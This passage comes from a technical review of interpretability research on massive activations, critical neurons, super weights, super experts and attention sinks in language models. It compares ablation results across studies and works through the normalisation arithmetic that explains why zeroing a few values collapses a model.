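| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The 72-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude. The abstract gives this model's increase as "up to 20 orders of magnitude", but that figure is for Gemma-7B.

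The Gemma figure is too high for lost information to explain. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of about 256,000. A perplexity far above that means the model gives the right tokens much less probability than even guessing would, which is what spoofing produces.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compares two models that process both images and text. Ablating five neurons was enough to make LLaVA-1.5-7B stop producing any text, but the same search needed at least 1,200 for InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B. The larger count doesn't prove that InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B is sturdier, because a better search might find a smaller set.

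The models Qin and colleagues studied collapsed suddenly as more critical neurons were zeroed. When they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France, "Paris" had a probability of 74% with one critical neuron zeroed and 46% with two. With all three zeroed, the probability was 0.0005%, and 30,697 tokens ranked above "Paris". In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they tested every subset of the four critical neurons. Perplexity was 17.9 in the intact model, stayed below 25 with any three zeroed, and rose to nearly 1.6 million with all four zeroed. Testing components one at a time would have missed these neurons, as it misses backup heads.

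The same neurons were critical whether the input was an encyclopedia entry, a news item or a biography, and in five languages, as long as the input had at least ten tokens. They also stayed critical across several differently trained versions of the same model. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding after the ablation. At least two of the tests required answers in a fixed wording, so a model that could only print backslashes would score zero on them even if it still had the relevant knowledge.

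### Are the critical neurons sources of massive activations?

Qin and colleagues say they ruled out that their neurons are "scale outliers". Their main evidence is that the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This excludes rounding errors but not massive activations, which are large at any precision.

They also report that the ablation changed the "RMSNorm values" by exactly zero in every model tested. If these values are the normalised activations, this is hard to reconcile with a perplexity in the millions, since changing an early layer changes the input to all later ones. An exact zero would make sense if they had compared the learned gains, which ablation can't alter. They also removed the normalisations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct one at a time and the collapse persisted, but each removal left the others in place.

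A stronger point in their favour is that ranking neurons by activation size did not find the critical sets. Zeroing up to 1,000 neurons from that ranking did much less damage than zeroing the few they identified. The ranking might still miss a massive activation if it averaged over tokens, because a value that is enormous at one token can look ordinary in the average.

Other results of theirs fit massive activations well. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they multiplied the seven critical neurons' activations by different factors:

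| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.81 |

Reversing the sign of the values did far less harm than removing them, which suggests that the model mainly depended on their size. If the sign carried information, reversing it should have done at least as much harm as removing the values. Normalisation would behave this way, since it squares every channel before averaging, which removes the sign.

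Normalisation could also account for the sudden collapse. Suppose four channels hold equally large values. Removing three only halves the root mean square, because one quarter of the sum of squares remains. Removing the fourth reduces the root mean square to the level of ordinary channels, so the other values in the vector become much larger after normalisation. Qin and colleagues attribute the threshold to a "tightly coupled computational circuit", but four interchangeable sources of one large value would also produce it.

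The locations also match, since the critical neurons are mostly in the down-projections of the first and last layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, too, three of the five critical neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30 of 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks create massive activations and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Neurons in the last layers could therefore be critical because they help remove the massive activations before the final prediction.

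It is less clear what Qin and colleagues count as a neuron. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 feed-forward neurons, or 131,072 in all, but the share they report for its four critical neurons implies a total of about 62 million. They also describe neurons as being in the down-projection, whose outputs update channels. If a critical neuron is one of those outputs, zeroing it directly removes a massive activation.

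Su and colleagues' four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B write to four different channels, and the model's instruction-trained version has four critical neurons. But Phi-3-mini has 13 critical neurons and only six super weights, though the search may have included neurons that weren't needed to disable the model. Qin and colleagues don't list the neurons' positions, so the match in Llama-3.2-1B could be a coincidence. They acknowledge a possible connection with attention sinks, tokens that draw much of the attention regardless of their meaning. The evidence suggests that many of the critical neurons create, carry or cancel massive activations. Comparing the neurons' positions with the channels that carry massive activations would test this directly.

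### Super experts

Many recent large models replace the feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, which consists of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Su and colleagues asked whether some experts are critical, as some weights are. They called an expert a super expert if its largest output is in the top 0.5% of all experts, is more than a tenth of the largest in the model, and occurs in a layer where massive activations form.

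Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts. When Su and colleagues made the model skip them, perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86 and the model's massive activations disappeared. Perplexity was only 8.71 when the model skipped three random experts, and the same when it skipped three last-layer experts that produce extreme outputs but don't help form massive activations. The link between super experts and massive activations is partly true by definition, but the last-layer control shows that extreme output alone doesn't make an expert critical.

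Each of the three super experts contains one super weight, and all three weights write to channel 940. Zeroing only these three weights made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. Each expert has more than a million weights in its down-projection alone, but much of a super expert's importance seems to come from just one of them.

The number of components it takes to disable a model depends on which ability one measures. Perplexity can understate the damage. Skipping DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its average score on five demanding tests of mathematics, science and programming fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token given the correct preceding text. On the tests, the model has to continue from its own output, so errors build up, and both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 began repeating themselves.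 The damaged OLMo-7B, by contrast, had an enormous perplexity but still answered multiple-choice questions fairly well.

### Repairing the damage

In an online forum post about an informal repair of OLMo-1B, an independent researcher reported that zeroing one of the model's two known super weights raised its perplexity on a sample of WikiText from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model completed a sentence about where Tokyo is with "in the ocean" and kept repeating the phrase.

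The researcher then froze the model and trained a patch, a single vector added to the down-projection row that contained the deleted weight. This row holds all the weights from that layer's neurons to one channel. Training ran for 400 steps on a laptop, adjusting the patch to make the damaged model's predictions match the intact model's. Perplexity fell to 25.2, recovering about 93% of the lost performance on the logarithmic scale, and the model placed Tokyo in Japan again.

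The patch was nearly three times as large as the original row and pointed in quite a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction. It therefore did more than restore the old weight. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the repair much worse, so the model now depended on many weights where it had depended on one.

A patch this small, trained this briefly, can hardly have retaught the model its facts. The rest of the network must have retained them, and removing the weight had kept the model from using them. The experimenter proposed that the weight might serve marine concepts, because words such as "lobster" and "crab" were among those whose predictions changed most. But deleting the weight damages predictions in general, and a few words are weak evidence that it has a special role in marine concepts.

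The repair also showed that other weights in OLMo-1B could largely take over the deleted weight's work. Ablation therefore shows only that a weight is essential to a trained model while the model's other weights stay fixed. The channel may be harder to replace, but the experiment didn't test this, because the patch could write only to the channel that the deleted weight had served. The experiment also didn't show whether the patch restored the massive activation or compensated for its absence.

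## What are massive activations and how do they form?

Many of the critical weights, neurons and experts described so far seem to matter because they help to produce massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer's output. It is a single number, at one token and one channel. (An outlier dimension, by contrast, is a channel that is large at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has ten, and none of them is a channel with massive activations.)

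On one short text, the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B held about 40,000 values after a middle layer. The median size was 0.2, and the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The fifth largest, 157, was about 780 times the median and did not count as massive. The thresholds for what counts are a convention. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) studied smaller models, where the same pattern occurs at lower values, and followed the largest channel instead of applying a threshold.

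### Where they occur

Massive activations stay in the same few channels whatever the text. The tokens that carry them differ more from model to model:

| Model | Channels | Tokens | Largest size | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415 and 2533 | The first token and the first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 and 4743 | The first token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
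| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

LLaMA2-7B has two massive activations instead of four if a text has no full stop or line break. Sun, Chen and colleagues also ran the models on 100 passages of 4,096 tokens each to see which layers contain these activations. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same value until layer 30 of 32.

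Later work found exceptions. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found massive activations at words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two of Google's Gemma 3 models. In Gemma 3 the values can exceed 65,536, too large for a common 16-bit number format. Fahradyan and colleagues found similar values outside transformers, in the image classifier ResNet18 and in a simple network that recognises handwritten digits.

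### Setting them to zero and to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five tests of reading, common sense and school science.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
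| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so zeroing the massive activations left neither model with any measurable ability. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The infinite perplexity is presumably a numerical overflow, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. When Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B, they measured a perplexity of 8,977.

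Owen and colleagues examined 18 models. One, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. Zeroing them in the other 17 had very different effects:

| Harm from zeroing | Perplexity on WikiText before and after |
|---|---|
| Severe | LLaMA2-7B (5.13, 8,977), Llama-3.2-1B (9.07, 6,249), Llama-3.2-3B (7.26, 18,441), OLMo-7B (7.14, 15,550), Mistral-7B (4.99, 2.6 × 10⁷), Gemma-7B (6.40, 2.8 × 10²⁴) |
| Moderate | Falcon-7B (10.89, 109.65), Gemma-2-2B (8.05, 101.73), Gemma-3-4B (6.88, 172.25) |
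| Little or none | GPT-2 (30.42, 30.57), Phi-2 (64.40, 64.30), OPT-6.7B (10.99, 10.99), Falcon-2-11B (4.91, 5.28), Gemma-2-9B (6.38, 7.09), Gemma-3-1B (9.79, 10.21), Gemma-3-12B (5.49, 5.52), Phi-4 (6.08, 6.23) |

Setting massive activations to their mean values hardly changed perplexity in any of the 17 models, so they act as constants in all of them. But zero ablation shows them to be critical in only about half. Phi-2 is weak evidence either way, because its perplexity was very poor before the intervention.

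Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would harm, but the harm tended to be greater in models whose massive activations rise sharply in the first few layers, stay level and then drop sharply. Where they intervened may explain part of this. Like Sun, Chen and colleagues, they zeroed the values only in the layer where they first appeared. In LLaMA2-7B, a single block adds nearly the whole value, so later blocks don't restore it. In Phi-2, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-2-11B, the values build up over several layers, so later blocks may have restored much of what the experiment removed. This can't be the full explanation, because the values also grow from layer to layer in Gemma-3-4B, which zeroing harmed considerably.

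When Gemma-2-9B's input lacks the special marker that normally opens a text, the massive activations vanish and perplexity rises from 6.38 to 122.60. Losing the activations probably doesn't cause most of this increase, because zeroing them with the marker in place raises perplexity only to 7.09.

Small models can also depend on massive activations. When Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 21.1%. Zeroing six random activations lowered it only to 40.6%.

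### Why zero is such a damaging replacement

The normalisation before each block explains much of the damage. Take again a token with 4,096 channels, but let two of them hold 2,500 and −1,500, close to the real values in LLaMA2-7B, and let all the others hold 0.2. The root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2500^2 + 1500^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 45.6$$

Normalisation divides every channel by this number. If the two large values are zero instead, the root mean square is only 0.2.

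| | Two spike channels after normalisation | Each other channel after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes in place | 54.9 and −32.9 | 0.0044 |
| Spikes set to zero | 0 and 0 | 1.0 |

Zeroing the two numbers makes the other 4,094 about 230 times larger after normalisation, which scales every vector to the same length, here 64. The next block therefore receives an input of the usual length, but almost at right angles to the original input (cosine similarity 0.004).

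Once the spikes form, the next block receives nearly the same vector whatever word the token represents. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B that the vectors of tokens about to acquire massive activations were quite different, but had cosine similarities close to 1 afterwards. During training, later blocks always received this near-constant vector at the first token. If a researcher zeroes the spikes, those blocks instead receive a vector of ordinary word content there. Almost all the damage therefore comes from spoofing, since the constant vector carried hardly any information to lose. The damage spreads to later tokens because they attend heavily to the tokens with massive activations, which act as attention sinks.

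The same arithmetic explains why replacing the spikes with their means is harmless. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest spikes each have a standard deviation of only 5.5% of their size. If both grow by 5.5%, the root mean square also grows by 5.5%, so their normalised values stay at 54.9 and −32.9. The normalised values of the other channels fall from 0.0044 to 0.0042.

Normalisation doesn't fully explain why Llama-7B collapses without its super weight. When Yu and colleagues removed that weight, about a quarter of the massive activation remained. If both spikes shrink to a quarter of their size, the other channels come out at 0.018 after normalisation, which is still negligible, and the direction of the vector hardly changes. Removing the weight must have done other harm, perhaps by changing the balance between channels or the values at other tokens.

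The effect also requires a few channels to make up nearly all of the vector's length. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained briefly, many channels at the first token were large, so zeroing the largest changed the root mean square by only about 5%.

### How a feed-forward block creates them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured what each block adds to the residual stream. They number attention and feed-forward blocks together, so the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B contain 64 blocks. In that model, massive activations enter at block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2. They call a block that introduces massive activations a step-up block, and most models they studied have one or two.

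Let $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ be a token's normalised vector. Neuron $i$ multiplies two numbers, each a dot product of $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ with a row of weights, $\mathbf{g}_i$ from the gate matrix and $\mathbf{u}_i$ from the up matrix. It then writes to channel $k$ through the down-projection weight $W_{ki}$. The block as a whole adds this to the channel:

$$y_k = \sum_i W_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_i^\top\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\,(\mathbf{u}_i^\top\tilde{\mathbf{h}})$$

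Using 1,024 sentences, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B's step-up block, SiLU left most of the gate values of spike tokens (tokens with massive activations) roughly as they were. If one drops SiLU from the formula, the output becomes a quadratic form, in which every term contains two entries of $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ multiplied together:

$$y_k \approx \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top U_k\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{ki}\,\mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{u}_i^\top$$

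Swapping the rows and columns of $U_k$ doesn't change the result, so one can replace $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and stretches vectors along each of them by a factor called an eigenvalue. For most channels no eigenvalue of $S_k$ stands out. For the spike channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. With $\mathbf{s}$ as its eigenvector, of length one, the output is approximately

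$$y_k \approx \lambda_k(\mathbf{s}^\top\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2$$

This large eigenvalue comes from a few neurons whose gate and up rows point in nearly the same direction and whose down-projection weights to the spike channels are exceptionally large. Super weights are weights of this kind. Each of these neurons multiplies a number by a near copy of itself, which roughly squares it.

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. The eigenvector has length 1. With the gains absorbed into the weight matrices, the normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels. So $\mathbf{s}^\top\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and

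$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

The last line of the derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* mistakenly has $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ instead of $\lambda d\cos^2\theta$, dropping the square that appears in the line before it. For $d = 4{,}096$ and a cosine of 0.5, the correct value is $1{,}024\lambda$, but the printed formula gives $32\lambda$.

The formula explains several features of massive activations. A token gets one only if its vector points towards the trigger direction $\mathbf{s}$, and few directions in a 4,096-dimensional space do. The output depends on the square of the cosine, so doubling the cosine quadruples the output, and the spike in each channel always has the same sign as $\lambda_k$.

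The spike channels also share almost the same trigger direction, so they should spike together, in fixed proportions set by their eigenvalues. The four values from LLaMA2-7B fit this prediction well if the two larger ones belong to one token and the two smaller ones to the other, because the ratios between channels are then 2,622 / 1,547 = 1.69 and 802 / 477 = 1.68.

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced the spike to a handful of neurons in one early feed-forward block. Zeroing the gate and up rows of the five most active neurons raised Llama-3.1-405B's perplexity from 1.41 to 1,786. When they instead kept those five neurons and zeroed the rows of all the others in the block, perplexity was 2.47, and average accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 76.4%. They conclude that training concentrates on these weights. A more cautious reading is that the rest of the model depends little on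 anything this block computes except the spike.

Massive activations can also form without this kind of amplifier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard block, 688 when they replaced the block with a single matrix, and 637 when they replaced it with extra attention blocks. Without the amplifier, the values accumulated gradually over many layers.

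Changing the normalisation had a stronger effect. Adding an extra normalisation at the end of each block reduced the largest value to 520 and gave a perplexity of 9.8, slightly better than the standard model's 10.1. Normalising only the queries and keys at the input to attention reduced the largest value to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. A model can evidently learn to predict text just as well without such large values, although one that has learned to rely on massive activations may collapse if they are removed.

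### Why almost any first token triggers them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a text. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens had massive activations in that position. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, the share ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, and the same tokens rarely had massive activations in later positions.

The reason lies in the attention block. A token can't attend to anything after it, so the first token can attend only to itself, and every head gives it a weight of 1. The queries and keys no longer matter. What the attention block adds is the token's normalised vector multiplied by a fixed matrix:

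$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1) = \sum_{j} W_O^{(j)\top} W_V^{(j)\top}\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1 = W_{VO}^\top\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1$$

where $W_V^{(j)}$ and $W_O^{(j)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $j$. At later positions, the block mixes in content from other tokens, which varies with the text. At the first position it performs the same operation in every prompt, and in the trained models this operation turns the vector towards the trigger direction.

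The algebra explains why context makes no difference, but not why nearly all words end up close to one direction, which depends on the matrix each model has learned. The few exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their vectors are still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them.

Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations in a similar way. Their vectors line up with the gains of the early normalisations, which makes them unusually large after normalisation. In many heads, the token then attends mainly to itself, so it behaves much like the first token in the text.

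Massive activations do not appear at the first position in every model. Oh and colleagues found that, in one example, Mistral-7B had them at the first full stop but not at the first word. When they put the model's text-opening marker at the start, the massive activations moved to the marker. When they put the marker at the end, both it and the full stop had them.

### How they persist and disappear

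In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, the middle blocks typically change the spike channels by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike, so the spike persists in the residual stream. When Fahradyan and colleagues removed the residual stream from some of their networks, large values still formed in the early layers but mostly did not spread to later ones.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the late blocks that cancel massive activations step-down blocks. They found the same unusually large quadratic forms in these blocks as in step-up blocks. LLaMA2-7B has one step-down block, block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31. Qwen2.5-14B has four, one in each of its last four layers.

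The long plateau is typical of models that use full attention in every layer. Some newer models use linear attention, which requires less computation, in most layers. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), massive activations in these models can appear as isolated spikes just before the full-attention layers. As full-attention layers become more frequent, the spikes merge and the pattern approaches the usual plateau.

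### One direction, one channel or one layer?

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues object that SiLU is close to linear in only a few models. They compared the first token's gate values before and after SiLU using cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths, which would both be 1 if SiLU changed nothing.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
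|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They consider the assumption approximately true only for LLaMA2-7B. They propose instead that a single channel of the block's input controls the spike. In Llama-3.2-1B this is channel 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one random text, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B it is channel 310, which isn't one of the two channels where the massive activations then appear.

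Their derivation lets the value $x$ of this one channel grow while the others stay fixed. SiLU then passes on the gate value of each neuron whose gate weight from the channel is positive, and shuts off those whose weight is negative. The output approaches

$$\mathbf{y} \approx x^2 \sum_{j} \alpha_j\,\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$$

where $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$ is the direction in which neuron $j$ writes to the residual stream. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the product of the neuron's gate and up weights from the channel and the length of its column in the down-projection, or zero if SiLU shuts the neuron off. In Llama-3.2-1B, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients, and it writes almost entirely to the spike channels. This fits the finding of Su and colleagues that the model's four super weights all lead from one neuron.

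A large value in channel 894 is enough to cause massive activations, even when the input is meaningless. Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers and moved the largest one into channel 894, and massive activations appeared. None appeared when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead.

There is less evidence that channel 894 is needed to trigger the spike. In a second experiment, they overwrote the channel at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token drew in the next layer. The token drew 89% at every setting from the channel's normal value of 8.8 down to −2.5, and the figure fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. The channel's value at other tokens is around 1 or less, so giving the first token an ordinary value did not stop it from drawing attention. This suggests that other channels help trigger the spike.

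The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. If the trigger direction points almost exactly along channel 894, then $\mathbf{s}^\top\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is nearly $x$, and both formulas make the spike roughly proportional to $x^2$. They differ over the neurons that SiLU shuts off, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues include in their matrix. The comparison in the table covers thousands of neurons, but only a few produce the spike. If those few have large positive gate values, the quadratic formula can still hold for them in a model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where SiLU changes most of the others. Measuring SiLU's effect on only the neurons that produce the spike would show whether the formula holds.

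In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. They attribute the activations to the layer's normalisation, which has large gains on the channels where the first token is already strong, and to the feed-forward block, which then amplifies the result. This is compatible with the quadratic account, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues absorbed the gains into the weight matrices and so counted both effects as one.

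Their removal experiments support the division of labour but suggest that "single layer" is too strong. Without the normalisation in that layer, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle layers and later faded, so other layers can produce them to some extent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found two step-up blocks in Qwen2.5-7B, in layers 4 and 5.

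The studies mostly agree on the layer where massive activations first appear. For Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues and Sun, Canziani and colleagues both found the jump in activation size at layer 7. The results for Llama 3 differ: Shi and colleagues place the jump at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but Oh and colleagues found it at layer 2 in Llama-3-8B, and Mao and colleagues found it at layer 2 in a DeepSeek model derived from Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because the groups define the jump differently, but nobody has yet reconciled the results.

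### How they arise during training

A model with random starting weights has no massive activations. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), researchers followed the ratio of the largest activation to the median in the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Across 188 layers, the ratio closely followed a curve of this form:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-bx}\log x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0$$

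Here $t$ is the training step, and the other letters are constants fitted to each layer. The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly at first, and the exponential can later bring it down. The curve explained 98.4% of the variation on average, and in many layers the ratio peaked early and then declined.

The decline seems to come from weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. McClendon and colleagues took a model near its peak and trained it further. The median activation kept growing without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even though they held the learning rate constant. The massive activation was noisier and only levelled off under those conditions.

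In further runs with different amounts of weight decay, the peak height was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so cutting the decay to a quarter about doubled the peak. With no decay, the massive activation never peaked during the experiment. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same tendency in their 7-billion-parameter models, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 without improving perplexity.

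Which channels are involved depends on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their training seed. The three largest channels were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the same three channels remained the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 until the end of training. The number 1415 in LLaMA2-7B therefore has no special significance, and a different seed would probably have put the massive activations in other channels.

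## What purpose do massive activations and attention sinks serve?

The tokens that carry massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which means that later tokens attend to them heavily regardless of what the sink tokens mean. The most common sink is the first token of the text, which receives almost 80% of the attention in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025). Researchers disagree about what models gain from either phenomenon. The two need separate explanations, because retraining experiments have produced models with many sinks and no massive activations, and models with enormous activations and few sinks.

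### How a head can add almost nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can't ignore every token. Suppose its scores for ten tokens are all 0 because none of them is relevant. Softmax gives each token a weight of 10%, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. Now add a sink with a score of 5. The sink's weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 10\,e^0} = \frac{148.4}{158.4} \approx 0.94$$

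and the other ten tokens share the remaining 6%. If the sink's value vector is also short, with a length of 0.05 against 1 for the others, the length of the head's output is at most 0.94 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 1, or about 0.11. The head now adds very little.

More generally, let $p$ be the weight on the sink, $\mathbf{v}_s$ the sink's value vector, and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ the output the head would have if the sink weren't there. Then the head's output is

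$$\mathbf{o} = p\,\mathbf{v}_s + (1-p)\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}$$

If $\mathbf{v}_s$ is close to zero, the sink just multiplies the head's normal output by $1-p$. This factor can differ from token to token because the sink's score depends on the current token's query. With a score of −5 instead of 5, $1-p$ would be 99.9% and the head would work almost as if there were no sink.

If $\mathbf{v}_s$ is long, the same attention pattern makes the head add nearly the same vector at every token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) calls this a broadcast, calls the case where $\mathbf{v}_s$ is short a no-op, and points out that the two can't be distinguished from attention patterns alone.

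*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that softmax attention needs a sink for one simple task. The input is a start token followed by tokens with random content, one of which is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a one-layer model does this with a small enough error, nearly all of its attention at the non-trigger positions almost always goes to the start token.

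The proof is by contradiction. Suppose substantial attention went to ordinary tokens at positions where the output should be zero. Their value vectors would then have to be close to zero. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, so it couldn't output their average there.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that uses ReLU instead of softmax and solves the task without a sink. ReLU turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The theorem covers an artificial task and attention-only models, and it doesn't require the sink to carry a massive activation.

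### How massive activations produce sinks

Massive activations give a model a convenient way to make a sink. After normalisation, a token with massive activations is nearly zero outside its spike channels. In the LLaMA2-7B example above, the two spike channels came out at 54.9 and −32.9. The token's key in any head is therefore approximately

$$\mathbf{k}_s \approx 54.9\,\mathbf{r}_1 - 32.9\,\mathbf{r}_2$$

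where $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$ are the rows of that head's key matrix for the two channels. The key is almost the same whichever word the token stands for, so training can shape the head's queries to match it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to one another's keys.

The sink's score only has to be high relative to the other scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. A 1 among −4s has the same effect as a 5 among 0s. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that many scores between ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B were negative, while scores for the tokens with massive activations were slightly positive.

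*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key vectors are shorter than those of other tokens, and that its high attention scores come from the small angle between its keys and the queries. Its value vectors are also short, which fits the no-op interpretation.

A head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models with different head sizes. They measured the sink ratio, which is the share of heads that attend to a sink above a set threshold. The ratio was 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head, rose with every increase in size, and reached 46.0% at the standard size of 128 dimensions.

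### Heads that are idle on most text

Several heads in real models behave much like the one in Ran-Milo's task. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Ran-Milo also reproduces an example by Guo and colleagues from LLaMA2-7B. That head attends to many different tokens on GitHub code but almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text, so someone who studied it only on Wikipedia would find no function for it.

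Attention heads with a well-understood function can look idle. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, examined induction heads, which continue repeated text. On ordinary text, three of these heads in GPT-2 put between 79% and 97% of their attention on the first token. Li then gave the model a random string of tokens followed by a copy of that string. The heads still attended to the first token during the original string, but during the copy they put 84% to 93% of their attention on the position that induction requires.

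The amount of idling also depends on the prompt. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) compared prompts in Pythia-410M and found that middle-layer sinks were much stronger for some prompts than for others, although sinks first appeared at the same layer every time.

These examples are good evidence that sinks let heads switch off when they have nothing relevant to retrieve. They don't explain why switching off should require a value thousands of times the median, or show whether the constant has another use. Researchers have proposed several answers.

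### A bias term

Sun, Chen and colleagues think that massive activations let a model add a constant to the output of attention. They gave LLaMA2-7B the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and separated what the two sinks, "Summer" and the first full stop, contributed to that output from what all other tokens contributed. The sinks' contribution was nearly identical at every position, and it looked much the same for other texts.

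They then trained three small GPT-2 models. The first was standard, and the second had an extra token at the start of every text to serve as a sink. In the third, every head had its own learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$, which didn't belong to any token:

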